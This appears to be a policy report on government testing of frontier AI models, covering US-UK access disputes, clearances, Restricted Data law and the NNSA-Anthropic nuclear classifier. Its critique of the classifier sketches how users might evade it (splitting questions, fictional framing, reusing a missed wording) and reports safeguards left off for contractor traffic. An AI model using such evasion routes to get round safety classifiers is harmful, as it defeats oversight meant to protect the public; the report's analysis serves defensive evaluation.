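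In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Stan, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the White House was then weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

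Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the British. The company announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

The American reasoning makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Every additional copy could leak, and a government would like to repair its own networks first. But a testing institute is a small and fairly careful recipient, and delaying its access means the developer learns later about any problem that only British testers would have found. The official also told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 plan for joint feedback, though the policy may have applied only to recent models.

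On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give the British early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, noted that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. A developer that had planned a release around a British test in late September would still have had to delay the release or go without the test, so developers that rely on a foreign partner would be wise to have an alternative ready.

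### What an agreement must settle

A developer and its government partner should agree on what information each will give the other. In an ordinary testing agreement, the government receives the model and returns only a result, so a developer that needs facts has to ask for them specifically, whether as a briefing, a list of warning signs or the answer to a single question. The government will also want things from the developer, such as a version of the model without safeguards, an explanation of how it was trained, or records of past misuse. The term "information-sharing" in NIST's announcement is too broad to show which of these exchanges an agreement would include.

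They also have to decide who may see the results. The engineers who would fix a problem may not be cleared to read a classified report, so the developer should ask for a second version at the lowest classification that still lets someone act on it. Within the government, more than ten agencies take part in TRAINS, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the Center's staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. A company might be less comfortable with a political adviser knowing its model's weaknesses than with a biologist at a national laboratory knowing them. Allied institutes also have their own partners. The British institute, AISI, agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. An agreement should name the recipients and require the company's consent to add others.

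The use of findings is likely to cause more trouble, because the agencies that know the most about attacks also have other responsibilities. Suppose a model under test finds an unknown flaw in a popular email program while an NSA specialist is watching. The developer will probably want to warn the program's maker, but the NSA may prefer to keep the flaw for its own spying. The agreement should therefore specify in advance who reports such flaws and how soon. It should also cover the use of findings in trade and procurement, since NIST lists an understanding of international AI competition among the aims of the 2026 deals, and a result obtained for safety reasons could influence a contract. A company could also misuse findings by advertising its model as "tested by the US government" when the government tested it only on chemistry, so the agency may want to approve the wording.

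Confidentiality terms have to protect the company's unreleased model and the government's secrets without hiding the result. Current protections favor the government. An employee who leaks classified information commits a crime, but an agency that delivers its feedback two months late under a non-binding memorandum breaks no law. Developers also can't count on the Center to inform the public, because the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*). A company that wants outsiders to trust its assessment should get permission in advance to publish a few facts, such as which version the government tested, in which fields, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. It should also commit to publishing them whether or not the result is flattering,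 because otherwise readers will learn to assume that silence means a bad result.

Finally, the two sides need a plan for a test that goes badly. The 2026 announcement refers to voluntary product improvements, which suggests that the developer still decides what to change and when to release. But the government also has compulsory powers. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). Even if the order had nothing to do with voluntary testing, a company will consider it before handing over a model with the safeguards removed.

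The government can hardly promise never to use these powers, but it can promise a procedure that includes a deadline for telling the company about a serious finding, a chance for the company to reply, and a second test after the repair. Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If testers took all 30 days and reported only on the last one, the company would have no time for repairs unless it postponed the release. An interim report after ten days would leave 20 days for repairs.

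The hardest case is a finding so sensitive that the government will tell the developer to delay a release but not why. The developer then has to hold back a valuable product, perhaps for months, on the word of officials. The delay would be easier to accept if at least one of the developer's own employees knew the reason. Before testing starts, the developer could propose a senior employee for a security clearance and give that person the authority to stop a release without telling colleagues why.

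## Handling clearances, secure facilities and classification law

A developer's employee will probably wait six to eight months for a security clearance, and even then won't be able to read classified information at their usual desk. The company needs its own approval to hold such information, and someone has to provide a suitable room and computers. A developer can avoid much of this by taking the model to government staff who already have clearances, but that has drawbacks too.

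### Clearing people

A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor any application for a US security clearance, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors. Defence companies get sponsors through their contracts. A developer whose only tie to the government is a voluntary testing agreement has to persuade an agency that the developer's staff need classified information. The best time to do that is while negotiating the agreement.

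The clearance level an employee needs depends on what they have to read. Reports that could expose an informant or an intercepted phone line are often Top Secret, and reading them usually requires a further approval for intelligence material. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, called L and Q, and an employee generally needs a Q clearance to see secrets about warhead design.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports the agency's latest average waiting times for people who work for defence contractors:

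| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigating the person | 59 | 97 |
| Deciding whether to grant the clearance | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, from the body that oversees vetting reform, gives 40 days for the group that includes Secret clearances and 60 days for the group that includes Top Secret. These figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. The council also says that about 80% of workers can start their jobs before their vetting is complete. That does little for AI developers, because their engineers already have jobs and are waiting only for access to classified information.

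Even the longer figures may be wrong. Government auditors found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a trade guide. DCSA's queue is also growing again, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year.

Clearances take about eight months, and NNSA's testers had to switch to a new version of Claude within months of starting, so a developer has to put people forward before it knows which model they will work on. It can also hire someone who already has a clearance, since the Defense Department takes only about two days to accept one when a person moves within the department. The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* counts about 1.26 million people with Top Secret clearances, though presumably few of them know how to test a language model. It puts the extra pay for mid-career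 staff with high-level clearances at $30,000 to $45,000 a year, which a leading AI developer could easily afford.

Agencies also have to wait for clearances. CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for theirs in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The specialist a developer needs from CISA may not have started work yet.

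Foreign staff are harder to clear because only US citizens can get a full US clearance. In rare cases the government gives a foreign citizen limited access to information up to the Secret level, but not to Restricted Data. Many researchers at American developers are foreign citizens, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The person who knows most about a company's biological tests may therefore be ineligible for a full clearance, and a British clearance would not by itself give them access to American files.

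### Approving the company and its rooms

A company that wants to hold classified documents needs a facility clearance, which assesses the company as much as its buildings. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the company's top manager and the officials responsible for security must hold clearances.

Officials also check whether foreign owners, lenders or directors could gain access to classified information or influence the work. If a foreign investor holds only a small stake, the board may just have to promise to keep that investor away from classified matters. Foreigners who control the company may have to hand most of their power over it to government-approved American citizens. These checks are unlikely to be a formality for AI developers, which raise large sums abroad. SoftBank of Japan, for example, is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

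One common solution is to put government work in a separate subsidiary, as Google has done with Google Public Sector. This makes it easier to keep classified information from foreign owners and staff. But it can also leave the cleared employees in a part of the company that sells to the government, separate from the team that writes the misuse assessment.

The Energy Department has separate rules for private companies that hold Restricted Data. Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 1016* lists requirements for approving companies' facilities and protecting the data they store. A company can apply for a permit to see such data, but the permits cover information "applicable to civil uses of atomic energy", according to the legal site FindLaw. A permit might help a developer with questions about reactors, but one that wants to ask about warheads would presumably have to work with NNSA directly.

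The most sensitive intelligence must stay in a specially approved room with controlled entry, alarms and protection against eavesdropping. Visitors leave their phones outside, and the computers are cut off from the public internet. Building such a room is expensive, so a developer with two or three cleared employees would do better to borrow one. The employees can travel to an agency's office, read the documents there and leave their notes behind. This works for an occasional briefing but is very impractical for a test that takes weeks.

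A June 2026 presidential order may make some of this easier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. But the stated purpose is to help secure American AI technology, so an agency could fulfil the order by helping a company keep spies out, without clearing anyone to see classified information about weapons.

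*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also concentrates on protecting the developers. It proposes that they set up their own clearance-like systems for access to sensitive work and hire facility security officers, who manage clearances at defence contractors. An internal clearance would not entitle anyone to read government secrets. A security officer would be useful with either kind of clearance, and a developer can hire one while still looking for a sponsor.

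### Clearing the staff or moving the model

If a developer's own staff get security clearances, they can apply what they learn to every model the company builds, within the limits of what they may disclose. But clearances take a long time, foreign colleagues are excluded, and the agency is reluctant to share its secrets with more people. Developers can avoid these problems by taking the model to people who already have clearances. NNSA tested Claude this way, in what Anthropic told Axios was a top secret environment.

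The developer then has to protect the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. A company normally keeps weights on a few well-guarded servers, and installing the model in a government facility adds another place where someone could steal them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

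The risk of leaks depends on how much access the testers get. If a cloud company runs the model in its own classified data centre, government staff can question it without handling the weights, but this limits what they can find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that the most accurate evaluations let testers examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, because these methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questions alone miss. It also warns that deeper access makes leaks more likely.

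Testers in a secure facility also lose many of their normal tools. A developer's engineers usually run thousands of questions through a script, download code when they need it, and ask colleagues for help. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, an unclassified military platform where users could not build agents or connect their own programs to the models, and classified systems are unlikely to be more convenient.

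A missing tool can change a test's result. OpenAI's deep research tool, for example, relies on web searches, so it would look much weaker than it is in a room without internet access. Testers could load a stored copy of part of the web, but they would have to guess in advance which pages the model would need.

Test results may have to stay in the secure facility. If a specialist asks the model a question that contains classified information, the question is classified, and the model's answer probably is too. Even a harmless transcript may need a review before it leaves, to confirm that it contains nothing classified.

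For a single question about a particular model, moving the model to an agency is usually better, because the agency can answer without sharing secrets more widely. A developer that keeps needing advice on its threat models has more reason to get a few people cleared. It can also send cleared engineers to work inside an agency. A Small Wars Journal commentary (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic that places cleared AI specialists where they can help evaluate commercial models. Such engineers would know how to get the best performance out of a model, which a weapons expert working alone might not.

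### Commercial models on military networks

By September 2026 the US military was using several companies' models on its classified networks. The Defense Department had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes funded by these contracts became the basis of the tools on those networks.

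By then the department was phasing out Anthropic's models. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". The department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In September a senior official told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models.

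Having models on these classified networks should make some secret testing easier, because the government has already approved the computers and the company has already accepted the risk of putting its model there. A cleared specialist could, in principle, ask the model about a classified attack method right away.

The military version of a model may differ from the public one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found from contract records that the Pentagon had asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Testers can more easily find out what a model knows if it rarely refuses, but testing it reveals little about whether the public version would refuse to help a criminal. Further training for military work may also have changed the model's abilities.

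Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a misuse assessment is most useful before release and military users tend to get models late. NSPM-11 orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Some approved networks will also be unsuitable. Permission to process military secrets does not automatically cover Restricted Data, and officers planning operations may not want testers on the same system.

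The spread of commercial models probably helps most with testing models already on sale. Dedicated facilities would be better for unreleased models. NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes high-security AI computing centres and a test range for national security uses, but the test range depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum also lets agencies make exceptions for testing and for sharing threat intelligence when they end contracts with companies that have broken its policies, so a company can lose its military business and still have its models tested.

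### Restricted Data and what a model works out for itself

Most government secrets become classified when an official decides that they should be, but Restricted Data is classified automatically, so lawyers call it "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it.

Suppose a developer's engineers ask a model about weapon design, and the model combines facts from forty public papers into a correct description that nobody has published. The engineers have no clearance and can't tell whether the description is correct, but they may now have Restricted Data on an ordinary company server. Emailing the description to a colleague to ask whether it is a problem would spread it further.

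A court considered this problem in 1979, when a journalist rather than an AI model had combined the information. Howard Morland had pieced together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews, and the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing it. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, accepting that the combination could be dangerous even though the parts were public. The government later dropped the case as moot, so no higher court decided whether the law it had relied on was constitutional.

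Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, see a high chance that courts would apply the same reasoning to a model's answers. That seems too confident, since their prediction rests largely on one preliminary ruling that binds no other court. They also suggest that if a company keeps the weights and can filter the model's answers, only the answers may be secret. If it publishes weights from which people can extract a weapon design, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the company can't take them back.

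To convict someone of communicating Restricted Data, the government must show that they intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe the information would be used to harm it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings about nuclear risk could help prove this. Their reading would increase the legal risk for developers that look hardest for the danger and are honest about it, and might encourage others not to look.

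The Energy Department's rules are less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether information that a private party produced without a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision, according to eCFR's *Title 10*, an unofficial but continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The department must then announce in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that it has made a decision, but it need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*.

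This protects private researchers from an overeager official, but it suits a magazine article better than a test that produces ten thousand answers, because the Secretary of Energy will not read them all. It is also unclear how a company should treat a worrying answer while it waits for a decision. The sensible course is probably to stop the test, restrict access to the answer and call the Department of Energy. Testing inside a government facility avoids much of this uncertainty, because trained reviewers there can check the results against secret guides that list what is classified.

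Some critics think the danger isn't real. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. This argument is good for facts that only experiments can supply, such as measurements from nuclear explosions, but weaker for designs that a clever reader could work out. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible one. The laboratory had to give them Q clearances first, because anything they came up with would be secret.

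### What a cleared employee cannot say

Suppose a developer plans to tighten its safeguards once a model can reliably explain a particular laboratory step, because public sources call that step the hardest. One employee gets a clearance and learns at a briefing that most groups fail somewhere else. The company's threshold is in the wrong place, but she can't tell the colleagues who set it.

She can't easily hint at it either. If she suggests testing another step, they will wonder why. If she reviews ten thresholds and objects to only one, they will know which one the secret concerns. She could look for a public article that makes the same point, but recommending it over others might confirm that it is correct.

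The rules on nuclear information are particularly strict about commenting on public claims. A person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, according to eCFR, because a comment could reveal which published claims are true. A leak doesn't automatically lift the restriction, so she may have to stay silent about something anyone can read online. The rule refers to published material, but a careful employee would treat a chatbot's answer the same way. If a colleague shows her one and asks whether it would work, she should decline to comment even if it is nonsense, because if she dismissed only the wrong answers, her colleagues would soon learn that her silence meant an answer was right.

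If a cleared employee includes in a threat model a public claim that might be classified, a reviewer has to check the document before she shares it. This requirement continues after she leaves the company. An uncleared colleague can speculate freely about where attackers get stuck, so it makes sense for that colleague to write the first draft.

The company can reduce the problem by clearing the person who sets the threshold and at least one other person who can challenge their judgment. The two can discuss the secret in an approved room and then change the threshold, but they still can't tell the rest of the team the real reason, and outside readers will see the threshold change without an explanation. A cleared employee can also ask the agency to approve a single unclassified sentence, such as "do not rely on this step as the main obstacle". Until the agency agrees, she has to let her colleagues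 keep using a threshold she knows is wrong.

### When the developer finds the secret

Sometimes the developer knows something the government does not. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

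Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details did little harm. The December weaknesses concern cryptography that people rely on now, although the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

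The law treats the discovery of a flaw in a cipher differently from a bomb design. Ordinary classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and mathematics has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a private researcher who finds such a flaw can generally decide whether to publish it. Decades ago, the NSA asked cryptographers to submit papers voluntarily before publication, but the arrangement broke down after about ten years as commercial use of cryptography grew. In 2026 the companies also chose to consult the government, and their statement mentions no order to keep quiet.

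The disclosure let the government begin protecting its own systems before the public knew. On 2 December, the NSA called for a faster move to newer cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The public announcements were less well organised. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack two days before the NSA's warning, and that officials issued a second, calmer statement on the same day as the warning. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was.

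What the companies got in return isn't public. They know what their models found, but the government probably knows more about which of its networks depend on the affected cryptography and whether a foreign state had already found the same flaws. Both would matter for a misuse assessment. An Anthropic researcher needs no clearance to know about a weakness they discovered, but might need one to read the government's analysis of it.

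The episode is also evidence against the idea that a model can reveal only secrets from its training data, unless someone had already published these weaknesses and nobody had noticed. Such discoveries are easier in mathematics, where a model can check much of its reasoning without a laboratory, than in nuclear design, which depends more on physical measurements.

### Older schemes for banks and utilities

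Banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure have dealt with classified warnings for much longer than AI developers have. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some of these operators' employees so that they can attend classified briefings on threats. But a bank's security chief may learn at a briefing which internet addresses an attacker is using and then be unable to tell the engineers who could block them.

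In a 2010 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than a third of the private-sector people it surveyed were receiving actionable information about cyber threats to a great or moderate extent. Companies had also asked for clearances and access to classified information. The survey is old and covers threats to computer networks, not weapons, but it suggests that developers should ask an agency what a briefing will enable them to do before they spend eight months getting someone cleared to attend.

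Through a later programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, Homeland Security gave classified signs of attack to a few cleared internet and security companies, which used them to filter their customers' traffic. A hospital or water company could be protected without clearing any of its own staff or learning what the filter was looking for. The department's inspector general reported in 2014 that limited outreach and resources had slowed the programme's growth, and that government staff still had to review the threat information by hand.

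## Turning secret knowledge into tools a developer can use

An AI developer could use a filter like the one Homeland Security gave to internet companies, but someone first has to put the secret into a form that staff without clearances may hold. Suppose an agency has files on six groups that tried to make a particular weapon and all got stuck at the fourth of eight steps. According to public sources, the second step is the hardest. The agency won't share the files, but it could release part of what it knows in several other forms.

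| Form | What the developer gets | What it could give away | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail result | "This model gives no serious help" | Almost nothing | Where any problem lies, and any verdict on the next model |
| Corrected priority | "Test step four before step two" | Which step the agency considers hard | How hard it is, and why |
| Warning signs | Topics and details that suggest work on step four | What a weapon builder needs to ask about | The reason for each item |
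| Test questions | Thirty questions on step four | With answers, parts of the method | Without answers, the ability to mark its own tests |
| Benchmark | A score on several hundred questions | Little, if the questions stay private | Detail about individual weaknesses |
| Classifier | A program that flags conversations about step four | Where it draws the line, to someone who can try many questions | An explanation for each flag |

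Even pass or fail results can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Suppose a model fails because of what it knows about one of eight steps. The developer could remove its knowledge of steps one to four, resubmit it, and see whether it passes. Each such test halves the possibilities, so three would identify the step. A developer is unlikely to do this on purpose, but ordinary repairs and retests could have the same effect. The agency can limit the number of tests or give a single verdict covering several weapons.

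A corrected priority is probably the best kind of advice for both sides, because it is one sentence long and applies to every model the company builds afterwards. In the water company example, the assessor only needed to hear that the chance of crossing to the pump controls was above 0.4. But staff who don't know the reason for the advice can't tell when it is out of date. If step four becomes easy because somebody starts selling a ready-made kit, the staff will keep testing it first until the agency tells them to stop.

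A weapon builder could use a list of warning signs as a guide to what to study. An agency can add a few irrelevant items so that someone who steals the list can't tell which ones matter, but each added item makes the developer flag more innocent people. The agency also has to judge the list as a whole, because US rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately.

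Test questions are most useful with their answers, but the answers are what an agency least wants to release. Even if all four options in a multiple-choice question come from public articles, the answer key reveals which article is right, and people with access to nuclear secrets are forbidden to confirm that. An agency can keep the key and mark the answers itself, but then the developer has to return to the agency with every new model's answers.

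A classifier can apply the agency's knowledge to millions of conversations without the people who run it having to read the list it is based on. If the classifier blocks an answer, the user finds out immediately that the question was sensitive and can try another wording. If it only alerts the company's staff, the user doesn't find this out but may get the answer.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

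NNSA used several of these forms in turn with Anthropic. It started in April 2024 with the red-teaming in a top secret environment, a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings, but told Axios in November 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on safeguards. NNSA used what its testers had learned to write a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. These are hard to tell apart because a student of reactor physics and someone who wants a bomb use many of the same words. The list presumably had to leave out Restricted Data. It is controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could read it without clearances,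 though they can't publish it.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. Developers commonly do this either by giving the list to a language model as instructions and having it read each conversation, or by training a smaller model on labelled examples. The first method is easier to update when the agency revises an item. The second is usually cheaper to run, but the model must be retrained after each revision. Anthropic has not published which method it used.

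NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier, but NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the prompts' intended labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

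Secret knowledge can enter a second time at this stage, when an expert tells the company that a score is wrong. The engineers can adjust the program without being told why. But each correction reveals a little, because an engineer who sees that one version of a question matters and another doesn't can guess the reason. NNSA evidently considered this disclosure acceptable with a few hundred prompts and a cooperative company.

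Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. The classifier works only from the text, so it may well miss a spy who writes like a scientist. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) therefore overstates its ability in describing it as a tool that can tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

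According to Anthropic, the classifier also worked on real conversations. It flagged deliberately worrying prompts that Anthropic's red-teamers sent to Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts because the red-teamers weren't writing for this test, but Anthropic does not report how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. When news from the Middle East set off false flags, a second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless because it had more context.

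### What the 96% figure can and can't establish

Anthropic announced that the classifier was 96% accurate. According to its technical post, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The post doesn't give the number of harmless prompts, but the percentages allow an estimate. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the total, so about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. The percentages would fit, for example, a set of 316 prompts with 85 harmless and 231 harmful, 12 of which were missed.

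The finding of no false alarms probably rests on fewer than a hundred harmless prompts. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of r that make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r of about 3/n, which is 3.5% for 85 prompts. The test therefore can't rule out that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless nuclear conversation in thirty.

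| Harmless prompts tested, with no errors | Highest false-alarm rate the test can't rule out | False alarms per million harmless conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Even a 1% false positive rate would be a serious burden. Suppose a developer receives a million harmless conversations and ten from people who want to build a weapon. The classifier would flag nine or ten of those ten, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be real. At ten minutes per conversation, reading them all would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and that person would probably be skimming by the end.

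These are upper limits. The true rate may be far lower, because the harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, while most requests to Claude are about other things and are unlikely to be flagged. The program that summarises flagged conversations also helps. If it removed 99% of the false alarms, about a hundred would remain, which staff could read in two or three days. But it might also discard some of the real threats, and Anthropic gives no figures for either.

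However, the calculation treats the test prompts as a random sample of real conversations, when Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples. Many were probably similar, and eighty-five similar prompts provide less evidence than eighty-five different ones. Anthropic also revised the classifier after seeing results and doesn't specify whether the published figures come from fresh prompts. If they come from the prompts that guided the revisions, they overstate the classifier's accuracy. The post says the test suggests the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but a few paragraphs later it describes the classifier wrongly flagging conversations related to the Middle East.

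The detection rate is more certain because it is based on more prompts. With 12 misses in 231, the rate on prompts like these is probably between 91% and 97%. But a determined user would write different prompts. He might split a question into innocent parts, write in code, or pretend to be working on a novel. If he found one wording that the classifier missed, he could use it every time. Someone who didn't know about the classifier would be easier to catch, because he would probably ask many questions and the classifier would only have to flag one.

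A classifier also catches nothing in conversations it doesn't run on. Anthropic runs the nuclear classifier on "a percentage" of Claude's traffic. If that were 10%, a detection rate of 94.8% would mean catching about 9.5% of all concerning conversations. Such gaps can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the company's own disclosure, that between May 2025 and April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. No accuracy test would have revealed this gap. About 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often not very well.

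### Critics of the nuclear work

Some critics think this work addresses a problem that hardly exists. Those quoted in WIRED point out that the basic science of nuclear weapons is about eighty years old and that states don't need a chatbot to build them. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 without one. Individuals have got surprisingly far too. Zhang and Henderson recall that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government classified his work.

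The critics are probably right about states, since a government that can enrich uranium can also hire physicists. But the Phillips case supports both sides. The information was in the library, but it took a physics student at one of the best American universities to assemble it, even if he called himself below average. A chatbot might assemble it for someone with no training in physics. Officials evidently thought his paper was worth suppressing, even though nobody had built anything from it.

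The better argument against worrying is that a design is useless without nuclear material, which the Frontier Model Forum's workshops identified as the main bottleneck. Suppose an amateur group has a one in a thousand chance of getting the material and an even chance of finding a workable design. A chatbot that guarantees the design would double the group's overall chance, but only from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. Whether that increase matters depends on how many groups try and how many people a bomb would kill.

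Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a model can't reveal secrets it never had also raises a doubt about the testing. If Claude knew nothing dangerous, NNSA's staff would have got reassuring answers whether their questions were good or bad. They could test the questions by giving a copy of the model some secret documents inside the secure facility and asking them again. If the copy's answers didn't reveal what it had read, the staff would need better questions. It is not publicly known whether NNSA has tried this.

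Both partners defended the work in general terms when they announced the tests. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, argued that companies need the government's expertise to assess certain risks. Wendin Smith of NNSA called it a "national security imperative" to test whether AI can produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Neither statement addresses the point about states. Anthropic's later post comes closer when it describes nuclear conversations as rare but high-stakes. That is a reason to spend a modest amount on them, but it doesn't prove that the risk is large.

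The classifier has one use that doesn't depend on this argument, which is to flag people who may want to build a bomb. Someone who asks Claude for help with one is worth noticing even if Claude's answer is nonsense, because he may go on to try something simpler. For this use, NNSA's list has to help identify people's intentions, and weapons designers may know less about those than police officers do.

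### Adoption by others, and the work in 2026

Anthropic announced that it would share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any developer working with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other developer has publicly reported using it. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes only aims for work on shared threat models, evaluations and safeguards, which could include such a tool.

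Another company may be using the classifier without saying so, since an announcement would tell people what to avoid. A company might also choose not to use it, because doing so would require getting NNSA's permission to see the list and adapting the classifier to its own users, who may talk about nuclear subjects differently. Developers that publish their models' weights have less to gain, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

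The partnership was threatened in early 2026 by the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The order was aimed at agencies' own use of Claude, but NNSA has to run Claude to test it, so a strict reading would end the testing too. The department has apparently not announced a decision on NNSA's work. In September 2026, Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

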